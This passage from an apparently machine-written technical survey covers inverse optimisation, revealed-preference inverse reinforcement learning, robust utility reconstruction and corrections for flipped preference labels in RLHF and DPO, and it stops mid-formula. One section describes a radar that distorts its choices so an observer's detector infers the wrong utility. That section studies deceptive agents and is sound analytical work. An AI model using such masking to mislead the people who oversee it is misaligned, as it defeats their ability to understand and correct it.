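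Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, allow far more general permitted sets. Their main bound, for uncorrupted choices, came from an AI system called Cogentic. The algorithm moves its estimate of w in the direction of the difference between the agent's choice and its own recommendation. It takes smaller steps in directions it has already explored, which keeps the sum of the squared step lengths finite. If the agent's choices can be worse than the recommendations by at most C in total, the regret is of order d + C.

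In this case, the learner must know an upper limit on C. Because the steps shrink, the estimate can move only a limited distance in total. An adversary can use up that distance with false choices, leaving an error that honest choices can never correct, so the regret grows with every round. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) gives a bound that grows only with the square root of the agent's total suboptimality, but also logarithmically with the number of rounds.

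Unlike the suboptimality certificates, these results bound the true value lost. They can do so because when the agent chooses something much better than the recommendation, that choice rules out some of the weights the learner still considered possible. But Cai and colleagues note that w still cannot be identified.

### When a decision reveals the objective

How much a decision reveals about the objective depends on the shape of the permitted set. Suppose x has two coordinates, each between 0 and 1, and the agent chooses the corner (1, 1). Every w with two positive components explains this choice, so the possible directions span 90 degrees. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (2026) points out that observing the same decision again can't narrow this range. Its method uses repeated noisy observations to estimate the decision, then reports every objective that explains it.

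A different permitted set can narrow the range. If the agent must choose between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the answer shows which component of w is larger and halves the range to 45 degrees. But a single false answer, if treated as true, excludes the true w. In the item-choice problems of Oki and Sakaue, even unlimited accurate data reveal only how the agent ranks the items. An agent who values three items at 3, 2 and 1 makes the same choices as one who values them at 100, 2 and 1.

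Oki and Sakaue also note that if the permitted set is curved, like an ellipsoid, one exact response reveals the direction of w. A certificate can then limit the error in the objective. On a disc of radius 1, the best response to a weight vector w of length 1 is w itself. Under an estimate ŵ of the same length, this response has a suboptimality loss of

1 − ŵ·w = ½‖ŵ − w‖².

If the average suboptimality on clean data is at most 0.02, ŵ is within √0.04 = 0.2 of w. This bound depends on assuming that the true objective is linear, with a weight vector of length 1.

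## Reconstructing utilities from constrained choices, and what noise does to it

The inverse optimisation methods above fit an objective from a family that the observer picks in advance. Revealed preference, a branch of economics that goes back to Samuelson (1938), needs no such family. It takes a list of budgets and purchases, tests whether any utility function could explain them, and constructs one if so. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, presents this as a form of IRL that generalises classical IRL for finite Markov decision processes in three ways. The observer tests whether the agent maximises any utility function instead of assuming that it does. The observer also runs experiments on the agent, for instance by setting the prices, instead of watching passively. And the agent's choices can be continuous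 quantities instead of actions from a finite list.

Much of the recent work on noisy records is about radar. In *Identifying Cognitive Radars*, Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues (2020) consider a hostile radar that adapts its signal to track a drone. The drone's manoeuvres act as prices, the accuracy of the radar's measurements as quantities bought, and a limit on the radar's overall precision as a budget. An observer who recovers the radar's utility can predict its next setting and jam the radar, so the radar benefits from misleading the observer.

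### Afriat's theorem

Suppose that in round t the prices are pₜ, the budget is 1 and the agent buys the bundle xₜ. Afriat's theorem, from 1967, states that the following are equivalent for any finite list of purchases:

- Some increasing utility function explains every purchase.
- There are numbers uₜ and λₜ > 0 such that uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of rounds s and t.
- The purchases contain no contradictory cycle. A bundle is "revealed preferred" to every other bundle that cost no more when the agent bought it. No chain of such preferences may lead from a bundle x to one that the agent bought when x was strictly cheaper.

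The number uₜ stands for the utility of the bundle, and λₜ for the extra utility that one more unit of money would have brought. If the utility is smooth and concave, and the agent buys some of every good, the inequalities follow directly: at the best purchase the gradient of the utility is λₜpₜ, and a concave function lies below its tangents. In the other direction, any solution gives a utility function,

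U(x) = min over t of [uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ)].

This function is concave and is made of flat pieces, at most one per round. It explains round t because any affordable bundle costs no more than xₜ, so the t-th term, and therefore the minimum, is at most uₜ for that bundle. The inequalities ensure that the function equals uₜ at xₜ. A linear program with two unknowns per round finds the numbers.

### Many utilities fit

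Take two rounds with prices (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.5), in which the agent buys (1, 2) and then (2, 1). Each bundle cost 1 when the agent bought it, and the other bundle would have cost 1.25. Neither was affordable when the agent chose the other, so the purchases are consistent. With u₁ = u₂ = 1 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, the formula gives

U(a, b) = min(0.5a + 0.25b, 0.25a + 0.5b)

for a units of the first good and b of the second.

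Like any utility inferred from purchases, this one is only ordinal, so an increasing transformation of it would fit equally well. The purchases don't fully determine its ranking of bundles either. The inequalities also allow u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 1.2, which makes the second bundle better, and u₁ = 1.2 and u₂ = 1, which makes the first better. The true utility might be √(ab), which produces these purchases and rates the two bundles equally. Clean data are therefore consistent with a set of utilities, and picking one of them gives no bound on how far it is from the true one.

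Krishnamurthy recommends working with the set. For new prices, the observer can list every purchase that is consistent with the earlier ones. In the example, at prices (1/3, 1/3), these are all the points on the budget line between (1, 2) and (2, 1). An agent with utility √(ab) would buy (1.5, 1.5).

### Groups that share a budget

Snow and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse RL for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination*, apply the theorem to a group, such as several drones that want to stay hard to track. Together the drones must keep the radar's average precision below a limit, which acts as a shared budget. The group coordinates if its choices are Pareto-efficient, which in this model means that they maximise a weighted sum of the members' utilities within that budget. The multi-agent version of Afriat's theorem requires numbers uₜⁱ and λₜⁱ > 0 for every agent i such that

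uₛⁱ − uₜⁱ ≤ λₜⁱ pₜ·(xₛⁱ − xₜⁱ) for all s, t and i.

Each agent then gets its own piecewise-linear utility from the formula above.

Snow and Krishnamurthy state the theorem for weights that stay the same in every round, but the inequalities do not guarantee this. Suppose the group has a budget of 3 at the earlier prices. Agent 1 buys (1, 1) and later (1, 4), while agent 2 buys (4, 1) and later (1, 1). Each agent passes, because its larger bundle contains the smaller one. But the group's totals are (5, 2) and (2, 5), and in each round the other total would have cost only 2.25. A group with fixed weights behaves like a single shopper and would never make these choices. Krishnamurthy lets the weights change from round to round, and the inequalities support this version. In this example, agent 2 would have more weight in the first round and agent 1 in the second.

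The inequalities for different agents have no numbers in common, so when the observer sees every agent's purchases, the group test is Afriat's test repeated for each agent. Independent shoppers with separate budgets would pass it too. A positive result is therefore evidence that each agent maximises some utility function, but only weak evidence that they coordinate. Krishnamurthy also describes a version for an observer who sees the group's total and a lower limit on each agent's share. That test has to search for a division of the total that satisfies every agent's inequalities at once, which requires a mixed-integer program.

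### The rationality residual

Now suppose that someone records the first purchase in the two-round example as (2.5, 0.5). At the first prices this bundle costs 1.375 and (2, 1) costs 1.25, so the agent seems to prefer (2.5, 0.5). At the second prices (2, 1) costs 1 and (2.5, 0.5) costs 0.875, so the agent seems to prefer (2, 1). Afriat's inequalities become

u₂ − u₁ ≤ −0.125λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −0.125λ₂.

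Adding them gives 0 ≤ −0.125(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible for positive λ. No utility fits.

The rationality residual is the smallest r ≥ 0 for which the relaxed inequalities

uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ [pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) + r]

have a solution, for every agent if there are several. In the example, adding them gives 0 ≤ (r − 0.125)(λ₁ + λ₂), so r must be at least 0.125, and u₁ = u₂ shows that 0.125 is enough. The residual is an amount of money, here an eighth of the budget. For a fixed r the problem is a linear program, so a computer can find the residual by trying different values. Snow and Krishnamurthy use it both to detect coordination and as the loss in a robust estimator of the utilities.

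The same example shows that the residual does not measure how badly the data have been altered.

| First purchase recorded as | Cost at first prices | Distance from true purchase | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), the truth | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (2.5, 0.5) | 1.375 | 2.12 | 0.125 |
| (3.9, 0) | 1.95 | 3.52 | 0.025 |
| (5, 0) | 2.5 | 4.47 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 2.24 | 0 |

A contradictory cycle disappears once the comparison with the smallest saving is removed, so only that saving matters. For (3.9, 0), the two savings are 0.7 and 0.025. The bundle (5, 0) is too expensive at the second prices to create a cycle, but every utility that fits this record ranks (5, 0) above (2, 1), even though the true utility √(ab) of (5, 0) is 0.

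An observer who knows that the budget is 1 would notice the three records that cost more than that. But a false record that costs exactly 1, such as (2, 0), cannot produce a contradiction here, because (2, 1) costs 1.25 at the first prices whatever the record contains.

The Houtman–Maks index, another measure Krishnamurthy describes, is better suited to data with replaced records. It is the largest share of the purchases that a single utility can explain. If the agent maximises a utility and an adversary has replaced at most a share η of its records, the index is at least 1 − η, because the genuine records are consistent with one another. A lower value means the agent is not a maximiser or more records are false. However, computing the index is NP-hard, and the largest consistent group may include false records.

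### A detector for noisy records

When the recorded choices are noisy, a positive residual could come from the noise or from an agent that does not maximise any utility. Snow and Krishnamurthy assume that each recorded bundle is the true one plus a random error eₜ whose distribution the observer knows. B denotes the largest value of pₜ·(eₜ − eₛ) over all agents and all pairs of rounds. If the true choices satisfy Afriat's inequalities, the recorded ones satisfy the relaxed version with r = B, so the residual is at most B.

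The observer cannot see B but can simulate it. The detector draws many sets of errors from their known distribution, computes B for each, and finds the share of simulated values that exceed the observed residual. It accepts coordination if this share is above a chosen level, say 5 per cent. The probability of rejecting a group that coordinates is then at most 5 per cent, apart from simulation error.

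The result depends heavily on the assumed distribution. For the record with residual 0.125, if each quantity has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, B exceeds 0.125 about 11 per cent of the time, and the detector accepts. With a standard deviation of 0.05, B exceeds 0.125 about 0.2 per cent of the time, and the detector rejects. In the first case, the detector accepts even though the false record is off by 1.5 in each quantity, or 15 standard deviations.

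No theorem limits the opposite mistake, accepting coordination where there is none. Krishnamurthy's monograph asserts that the agent is a maximiser exactly when the residual is at most B. A maximiser's residual is indeed at most B, but the converse fails because large errors can make B exceed any agent's residual. Snow and Krishnamurthy state only the valid direction. They call their detector optimal because, among statistics between the residual and B, the residual gives the fewest false rejections. This is a weak form of optimality, since a detector that always accepted would make no false rejections.

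Snow and Krishnamurthy simulated three agents over ten rounds, with 300 repetitions. For coordinating groups, the share of simulated B values above the residual stayed at 1 across the range of noise they tried, so the detector made no false rejections. For groups whose members chose at random, the share rose with the noise, making false acceptances more likely. After a false acceptance, the algorithm constructs utilities for agents that have none. Snow and Krishnamurthy suggest a level close to 1 when noise is low, which would catch more of these cases, but the theorem would then allow a false-rejection rate that is also close to 1. The comparison was also easy, because the alternative was random choosers rather than independent maximisers.

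An observer who controls the prices can adjust them step by step to lower the estimated rate of false acceptance, as Krishnamurthy and colleagues do. The detector's limit on false rejection still applies.

### Measurement error with an unknown distribution

Economists rarely know the distribution of errors in a household survey. Aguiar and Kashaev (2018), in *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error*, instead assume a centring condition, which fixes only some average of the errors. The condition might be that people report their total spending correctly on average, even if they systematically misreport individual items. The errors can depend on the true purchases and on one another.

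Their test checks whether some distribution of true purchases and errors satisfies both Afriat's inequalities and the centring condition. Some such restriction on the errors is necessary, because without one it is always possible to find errors that make the data consistent, and the test could never reject anything.

Accounting for errors changed the conclusions in both of Aguiar and Kashaev's applications. In a panel of Spanish households, the standard test, which assumes perfect records, had counted against a model in which people discount the future at a constant rate. Aguiar and Kashaev could not reject the model for people living alone, but still rejected it for couples. In a laboratory experiment, the standard test rejected utility maximisation for most participants. With errors assumed to average zero, the result for the same choices depended on the assumed source of error. Aguiar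 and Kashaev could not reject utility maximisation when they allowed participants to misperceive prices, but strongly rejected it when they allowed only slips in carrying out the choice.

Because the assumption is weaker, the test applies only to a population. Aguiar and Kashaev note that measurement error rules out recovering each person's preferences, but they can bound quantities such as average demand at new prices. This is a real limitation for IRL, which usually aims to recover one agent's reward. Snow and Krishnamurthy's detector avoids it only by assuming much more about the noise.

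### An agent that hides its utility

The errors discussed so far enter after the agent has chosen, but the agent can also distort the choices themselves. In *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?*, Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022) design a radar's choices to conceal its utility from an observer who uses Afriat's theorem. The idea first appeared in the shorter *How can a Cognitive Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2021).

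The radar has access to its own utility, so it can insert the true uₜ and λₜ into Afriat's inequalities and compute the slack in each. The feasibility margin, as the formula defines it, is the largest of these slacks. Pattanayak and colleagues take a large margin to mean that the observer can identify the utility with confidence. The radar therefore searches for the choices that lose the least utility while cutting the margin to a chosen fraction of its original value.

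In the two-round example with utility √(ab), both inequalities have a slack of 0.35. The agent can reduce the margin to zero by buying (4/3, 4/3) in both rounds. This uses the whole budget each time and lowers its utility from 1.41 to 1.33, or by about 6 per cent. The record is now consistent, with a residual of 0, and looks like that of an agent with utility min(a, b), who wants equal quantities at any price. An observer who inferred this utility would predict (1, 1) at prices (0.1, 0.9), but the agent would prefer (5, 0.56), which gives it a utility of 1.67 instead of 1.

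If the observer's measurements are noisy, the radar balances lost utility against the probability that the detector would reject the radar's true utility as an explanation of the record. The more weight it puts on hiding, the more similar its choices become from round to round, as in the example. In simulations with 50 rounds, Pattanayak and colleagues found that giving up a little performance greatly reduced the margin or greatly raised the rejection probability. They did not measure how far the observer's reconstructed utility was from the true one.

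The detector's guarantee does not help the observer here. It limits how often the detector rejects choices that some utility explains, when those choices are observed with independent noise of a known distribution. The guarantee still holds if the distorted choices fit a utility, but that utility may be the wrong one. If they fit none, it does not apply, and the detector may report that the agent has no utility when it does. The distortion is also not independent noise, since the agent computes it from the prices, its own utility and the test it expects to face. Aguiar and Kashaev's weaker condition would not detect it either, because the purchases of (4/3, 4/3) leave total spending exactly right.

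For masking to work, the radar must know which method the observer uses and, in the noisy version, how the observer's errors are distributed. Pattanayak and colleagues also assume that the observer does not suspect masking, and leave the game between a masking radar and a suspicious observer to future work. Krishnamurthy and colleagues explicitly excluded deliberately poor responses from their earlier model.

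A suspicious observer who can bound the size of the distortion has a valid test. If every recorded bundle lies within a distance δ of the agent's best purchase, the residual is at most 2δ times the length of the longest price vector, whatever the reason for the distortion. In the masking example δ is 0.75, so the bound is 0.83. The residual is 0, well below the bound, and the observer correctly concludes that the agent maximises some utility. However, that utility could still be either √(ab) or min(a, b).

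## Utility reconstruction with a Wasserstein ambiguity set

When the rationality residual is above zero, no utility explains the record exactly, and an observer who attributes this to noise still needs a way to reconstruct the utilities. Snow and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Identifying Multi-Agent Coordinated Sensing*, used DRO to do this for a network of radars. In 2025, they extended the method to other groups, such as the drones in the previous section. The method looks for the utilities that minimize the worst-case expected residual over a Wasserstein ball around the record. Both papers report smaller worst-case errors in simulations. However, the objective limits the residual rather than the error in the utilities, and if the data can take any value, the ball does not change which utilities are optimal.

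### From the ordinary estimate to the robust one

Let θ stand for all the numbers uₜⁱ and λₜⁱ in Afriat's inequalities, and X for a complete data set, meaning every agent's bundle in every round. Dividing the relaxed inequalities by λₜⁱ gives the slack that θ needs on X:

r(θ, X) = max over i, s and t of [(uₛⁱ − uₜⁱ)/λₜⁱ − pₜ·(xₛⁱ − xₜⁱ)].

The slack is never negative because the terms with s = t are zero. The residual of the recorded data set X̂ is the minimum of r(θ, X̂) over θ. The ordinary estimate inserts a θ that attains this minimum, along with the recorded bundles, into Afriat's formula.

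Snow and Krishnamurthy object that this estimate may be acceptable on average but very poor for some realisations of the noise. A small residual does not rule this out. In the two-round example, the false record (5, 0) has a residual of 0 but is 4.47 away from the true purchase.

Their robust estimate solves

minimise over θ: the maximum over Q in B of E_Q[r(θ, X)],

where B contains the distributions within a Wasserstein distance ε of the record. In the earlier DRO problems, the centre of the ball was a sample of many observations. Here the whole record is a single observation, so the centre is one data set with probability 1, and the other members of the ball are distributions over alternative data sets. With ε = 0.2, for instance, the ball includes a distribution under which the record is exact with probability 0.9 and the bundles are a total distance of 2 from their recorded values with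 probability 0.1.

If the clean data set lies within ε of the record, the optimal value is an upper bound on the slack that the chosen θ needs on the clean purchases. If that slack is r, each clean purchase falls short of the best affordable bundle by at most r times the largest λ, measured by the utility that Afriat's formula builds from θ and the clean purchases. The slack therefore bounds a suboptimality loss like the one in inverse optimisation. To derive a bound on the distance between predicted and actual purchases from this, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues needed candidate functions with a minimum curvature. Afriat's utilities are piecewise linear, so that argument does not apply here.

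### Three assumptions

Snow and Krishnamurthy make three assumptions:

- The noise in each bundle has a length of at most R.
- The length of every price vector is above some positive minimum.
- Every u lies between −1 and 1, and every λ between a positive minimum λ̂ and 1.

These conditions are meant to keep the possible data sets and the possible values of θ within closed and bounded sets. A duality theorem in Luo and Mehrotra's *Decomposition Algorithms for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Wasserstein Metric* (2017) requires this, and also requires that the loss be bounded and change at a limited rate as the data change. Bounded data are often realistic. Snow and Krishnamurthy point out that any physical sensor has a limited range, and Luo and Mehrotra give heart rate and blood pressure as examples.

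The second assumption is too weak for its purpose. The price vector (1, 0) has length 1, but it puts no limit on how much of the second good an agent can buy. Each price needs a positive minimum, which the simulations provide.

The third assumption can raise the smallest possible slack, although Snow and Krishnamurthy describe it as harmless because multiplying every u and λ by the same constant leaves the slack unchanged. Such scaling also leaves the ratios between the λs unchanged, and getting close to the residual can require an extreme ratio. For the false record (3.9, 0) in the two-round example, the residual is 0.025, and the slack approaches it only as λ₁ becomes tiny compared with λ₂. If every λ must be between 0.1 and 1, the smallest possible slack is 0.086, more than three times the residual.

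The same minimum affects their upper bound on the slack, 2(1 + R) + 2. The final 2 is the largest possible difference between two values of u, but the slack formula divides that difference by λ, so this term can reach 20 when λ̂ = 0.1. The error seems to matter little, because the bound only limits two auxiliary variables, and wider limits would work just as well.

### Adding the most violated data set

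Under these assumptions, the robust problem is equivalent to

minimise over θ, v₁ and v₂: v₁ + εv₂,

subject to r(θ, X) − v₂ d(X, X̂) ≤ v₁ for every possible data set X.

Here d(X, X̂) is the sum of the distances between possible and recorded bundles over all agents and rounds. As in the earlier duality argument, v₂ is the adversary's penalty per unit of distance, and v₁ is the largest slack it can cause after subtracting the total penalty. With M agents and T rounds, the problem has 2TM + 2 variables but infinitely many constraints, one for each possible data set.

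The algorithm adapts the one by Dong and Zeng, using whole data sets instead of single decisions. In each round, it adds the constraint that the current solution violates most, and it stops once no violation exceeds a tolerance δ.

Snow and Krishnamurthy state that the number of rounds is at most of order

(1/δ + 1)^(2TM + 2).

In their simulations, M = 3, T = 5 and δ = 0.1, so this is 11³², or about 2 × 10³³. But the algorithm stopped within about 10 rounds on average for every radius they tried.

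The gap is so large because the bound comes from Dong and Zeng's counting argument, which ignores how much each new constraint improves the solution. Dong and Zeng note that the number of rounds is usually far smaller. Their version of the bound also has GR₀/δ in place of 1/δ, where G limits how fast the constraints change and R₀ is the size of the region. Omitting GR₀ is legitimate when only the dependence on δ matters, but it drops a huge constant factor. If GR₀ were 10, the bound would be about 10⁶⁴. Luo and Mehrotra's related algorithm for robust logistic regression also performed well, typically needing 20 to 50 searches for violated constraints to reach five-digit precision.

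Each iteration is also manageable. The slack is a maximum over pairs of rounds, so a solver can look for the worst data set one pair at a time. With three agents and five rounds there are 60 pairs, and if the set of possible data sets is convex, each pair gives a convex problem in which only two bundles move. Updating θ is harder because the constraints multiply λ by v₁ and v₂. Fixing v₁ and v₂ makes the constraints linear in u and λ, so one can solve a linear program for each point on a grid of values of v₁ and v₂.

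For a given θ, the worst-case expected loss can sometimes be computed without the search over data sets. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) shows that this loss is the optimal value of a single finite convex program if the loss function is a maximum of linear functions and linear inequalities define the possible data.

The tolerance of 0.1 is quite loose. The budget is 1, so the algorithm may stop while a constraint is still violated by a tenth of the budget.

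### Two sets of simulations

In both papers, three simulated agents shared a budget of 1 over five rounds and bought two goods, with each price drawn uniformly between 0.1 and 1.1. Their purchases maximised the sum of their utilities. For quantities a and b of the two goods, the utilities were a + b, a + b^(1/4) and a^(1/4) + b in the 2024 paper, and ab, a + b and √a·b in the 2025 paper. Snow and Krishnamurthy added normally distributed noise to every quantity and raised any result below 0.01 to 0.01. They set the radius to 0.2 and repeated each simulation 100 times.

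Snow and Krishnamurthy measured error as the Hausdorff distance between the efficient choices under the true utilities and those under the recovered ones. They defend comparing choices rather than utilities on the grounds that different utilities can lead to the same efficient choices, and then make nearly the same predictions. Both error figures are averages over the 100 simulations, so the worst case must be a maximum within each simulation, presumably over different prices.

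| Experiment | Noise variance | Ordinary estimate: average, worst case | Robust estimate: average, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1 | 0.0627, 0.9012 | 0.0687, 0.4624 |
| 2025 | 0.5 | 5.96, 6.48 | 5.16, 5.76 |
| 2025 | 1 | 6.03, 6.53 | 5.10, 5.72 |
| 2025 | 2 | 5.97, 6.51 | 5.17, 5.74 |
| 2025 | 3 | 6.03, 6.45 | 5.15, 5.77 |

In the 2024 results, the worst-case error fell by almost half while the average error rose by about 10 per cent, which is the pattern one would hope for from a robust method. In the 2025 results, the average error fell at every noise level, and by slightly more than the worst-case error did. This improvement is too large to be chance, since each figure is an average over 100 runs and the standard deviations are at most about 0.4, but it looks like a general reduction in error rather than protection against bad cases.

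It is also odd that raising the noise variance from 0.5 to 3 left all four error figures in the 2025 results almost unchanged. Most of the error probably has some other cause.

The choice of utilities may be part of the explanation. The model requires concave utilities, but ab and √a·b are not concave. If an agent with utility ab has twice as much to spend, its utility quadruples, and for √a·b it rises by a factor of about 2.8. The sum of utilities is therefore highest when a single agent spends the entire budget. That agent is the one with utility a + b, unless both prices are below 0.25, when it is the one with utility ab. Both prices are that low in about 2 per cent of rounds. In about 89 per cent of simulations, the agents with utilities ab and √a·b would therefore buy nothing in any of the five rounds, and their records would consist entirely of noise. A numerical solver might have stopped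 at some other division of the budget, but that would violate the model's assumption that purchases are optimal.

The measured error can also depend on the scale of each agent's utility, which can't be determined from purchases. The formula for the efficient choices adds up the agents' utilities with equal weights, so halving every u and λ of one agent can change which choice maximises the sum, and therefore the error. This leaves the slack exactly the same, as long as λ stays above its minimum. Two estimates with the same objective value can thus have different errors, even when the data are clean.

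The simulations also don't test the certificate, because the clean data were far outside the ball. With a variance of 1, the noise moved the 30 recorded quantities by a Euclidean distance of at least 3.8 on average, even allowing for the minimum of 0.01. The distance used in the algorithm, which adds up the movements of the 15 bundles, averaged at least 10.7, more than 50 times the radius. Normally distributed noise also has no maximum size, contrary to the first assumption.

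The 2025 paper presents the method as crucial in adversarial settings, but all the noise was random. The only competitor was the ordinary estimate.

### Why the ball may change nothing

A more basic difficulty is that u and λ affect only the constants in the formula for r(θ, X). Each term inside the maximum is a linear function of the bundles plus a constant, and its slopes depend only on the prices, which the observer knows exactly.

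Let L be the length of the longest price vector. Moving the bundles by a total distance d changes each term by at most Ld, so it raises the slack by at most Ld. The average distance is at most ε for any distribution in the ball, so the expected slack is at most r(θ, X̂) + εL.

If quantities have no upper limit, the adversary can get as close to this bound as it likes. It takes the round t with the longest price vector and any other round s of the same agent. With a small probability q, it moves the bundle in round t by a distance of ε/q in the direction of the price vector. The term for this pair then rises from its original value c to c + εL/q. With probability 1 − q, the data stay as recorded. The expected slack is at least

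(1 − q) r(θ, X̂) + qc + εL,

which approaches r(θ, X̂) + εL as q shrinks to zero. Since prices are positive, the bundle never needs a negative quantity. The worst case is therefore exactly

r(θ, X̂) + εL.

The second term does not depend on θ, so minimising the worst case is the same as minimising r(θ, X̂). The robust estimate therefore has the same set of solutions as the ordinary one for any radius.

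This calculation uses the sum of distances, as the algorithm does, whereas Snow and Krishnamurthy define the ball with the Euclidean distance between complete data sets. If quantities can be any real numbers, the Euclidean distance gives the same result, except that the constant is √2·εL. If quantities cannot be negative, the Euclidean version may depend on θ, because moving a bundle towards zero gives only a limited gain.

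*Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* gives a simple example of the same effect. There is one observation, at 0, and the loss is zero up to 1 and then rises at a rate of 1. Moving the whole observation by 0.2 would cause no loss, but the worst-case expected loss for a radius of 0.2 is 0.2. The adversary approaches this value by moving a shrinking fraction of the probability further and further away.

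Byeon (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Two-Stage Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proves a closely related result for planning problems in which the loss is also a maximum of linear functions whose slopes do not depend on the decision. For both unrestricted and non-negative data, an ordinary Wasserstein ball adds a constant to the objective and leaves the best decision unchanged. In one example, a newspaper seller has observed a single day's demand, and the robust order under this ball equals that demand for every finite radius. Under a 2-Wasserstein ball, which limits the root-mean-square distance, the order shrinks as the radius grows. The order is about 93 if the observed demand is 100, the radius is 10, and each paper costs the seller half its selling price.

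In logistic regression, by contrast, the slope of the loss depends on the fitted weights, so the penalty discourages large weights and the ball changes the estimate. Luo and Mehrotra tested their robust version, with bounded data, on small samples from 11 data sets. It predicted significantly better than ordinary logistic regression in 24 of 44 comparisons and significantly worse in 7.

### What is left to explain the improvement

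The robust and ordinary solutions of Snow and Krishnamurthy's estimator can differ because the data are bounded or because several values of θ are tied. The two-round example with clean purchases (1, 2) and (2, 1) illustrates both. Each row of the table shows a θ that fits the recorded data without slack. The middle columns give the worst-case expected slack for a radius of 0.2, and the last column gives the purchase that the reconstructed utility predicts at prices (1/3, 1/3).

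| u₁, u₂ | λ₁, λ₂ | No limit on the data | Each bundle moves by at most 1 | 2-Wasserstein ball, no limit | Predicted purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.112 | 0.087 | 0.013 | (1.50, 1.50) |
| 0, 0 | 1, 0.1 | 0.112 | 0.087 | 0.013 | (1.09, 1.91) |
| 0, 0.2 | 1, 1 | 0.112 | 0.107 | 0.062 | (1.90, 1.10) |

Without a limit on the data, all three are equally good, although their predictions cover most of the range between the two observed purchases. If the true utility is √(ab), only the first prediction is right.

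If each bundle can move by at most 1, the adversary can no longer make enormous changes with tiny probability. It does best by moving both bundles by 1 with probability 0.1. Before the move, the larger of the two relevant terms is −0.25 in the first two rows and −0.05 in the third. The move adds 2 × 0.559 = 1.118, so the expected slack is 0.087 in the first two rows and 0.107 in the third. The robust objective now rejects the third row, whose inequalities were closest to failing. This is a benefit of bounding the data, and a 2-Wasserstein ball has a similar effect without any bound. But neither version separates the first two rows, because the λs have no effect on the slack when u₁ = u₂, so whether the prediction is correct depends on which row the solver returns.

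The differences in the table are all smaller than the stopping tolerance of 0.1, so the algorithm could return any of the three. More generally, even when the data are bounded, the robust estimate can lower the worst-case slack by at most εL compared with the ordinary estimate, provided that both methods use the same limits on θ. The ordinary estimate minimizes the slack on the record itself. Because the record belongs to the ball, no θ can have a worst case below this minimum, and the worst case of the ordinary estimate exceeds it by at most εL. In the simulations, price vectors have length at most 1.56, so εL is at most 0.31.

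It is therefore unclear why the errors fell. The descriptions of the simulations give neither R nor λ̂, which would determine how much the bounds on the data and on θ affect the solution. Running the same algorithm with a radius close to zero could test the cause. If the errors stayed at the robust level, the improvement would have to come from the solver's choice among tied solutions or from the limits on θ. Snow and Krishnamurthy tried several radii when measuring convergence speed, but they reported errors only for a radius of 0.2.

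A much larger radius would bring the clean data into the ball, but the certificate would then have little value. If every u is the same, the slack on clean data is at most 1, because no purchase costs more than the budget and no alternative has a negative cost. An observer therefore knows without any data that a slack of 1 is achievable. Covering the average noise in the simulations would take a radius of at least 10.7, and the certificate would then usually be above 10 when quantities have no upper limit.

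A forged purchase causes the same difficulty. With (5, 0) in the record and λ̂ no higher than 0.2, some θ needs no slack. For unbounded data, the robust solutions are then exactly the values of θ that fit the forgery, and all of them rank (5, 0) above (2, 1). The smallest ball that contains the true purchase has a radius of 4.47, and its certificate is 2.5, which is two and a half times the budget.

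## Learning rewards from corrupted preference comparisons

The only possible error in a comparison label is a swap of the winner and the loser, whereas a purchase record can be wrong by any amount. A learner who knows the rate of random swaps can correct for them. If an adversary chooses the swaps, any bound on the reward error depends on further assumptions about the data and the size of the reward.

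### How random flips distort a reward

Suppose raters prefer A to B 90 per cent of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap between them is log 9, or 2.20. If 20 per cent of the labels flip at random, A wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 per cent of the recorded comparisons, and the estimated gap falls to 1.05. As more labels are collected at the same flip rate, the estimate converges to 1.05 instead of 2.20.

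Random flips at a rate q below one half never reverse the ranking of a single pair, but they shrink large reward gaps by a greater proportion than small ones, because the recorded share of preferences for either response can't exceed 1 − q. At q = 0.2, no estimated gap can exceed log 4, or 1.39. This can reverse trade-offs. Suppose raters prefer a response with a factual error corrected 99 per cent of the time, and one with better formatting 90 per cent of the time. The true gaps are 4.60 and 2.20, so one correction is worth slightly more than two formatting improvements. After the flips, the gaps appear to be 1.35 and 1.05, so two formatting improvements appear to be worth much more than one correction.

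A learner who knows q can recover the true share exactly, as (0.74 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.9. But the result is sensitive to the assumed q, especially if it is too high. Assuming 10 per cent gives a gap of 1.39, and assuming 25 per cent gives 3.89. Assuming 30 per cent gives a share of 110 per cent, which no reward can produce. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts most real annotation noise between 5 and 20 per cent, a range wide enough to allow errors of this size in the assumed rate.

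### Correcting the loss instead of the share

Much of the recent work concerns language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons of responses. They then train the language model to score well on this reward while staying close to a reference model, usually its own earlier version. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It relies on the fact that the best policy π for a reward r satisfies

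r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt x,

where y is the response, π_ref is the reference model and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. The last term cancels when raters compare two responses to the same prompt, so DPO can apply the Bradley–Terry loss directly to the policy. The trained policy therefore contains an implicit reward, which false labels distort in the same way.

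Most pairs in such data sets have only one label, so there is no share to correct. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct the loss instead. Let g be the reward gap in favour of the recorded winner, and ℓ(g) = log(1 + exp(−g)) the usual loss. Their corrected loss is

[(1 − q)ℓ(g) − qℓ(−g)] / (1 − 2q).

Averaged over the random flips, the terms for the wrong label cancel, which leaves exactly the loss that the true label would have given.

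Since ℓ(−g) = ℓ(g) + g, the corrected loss also equals

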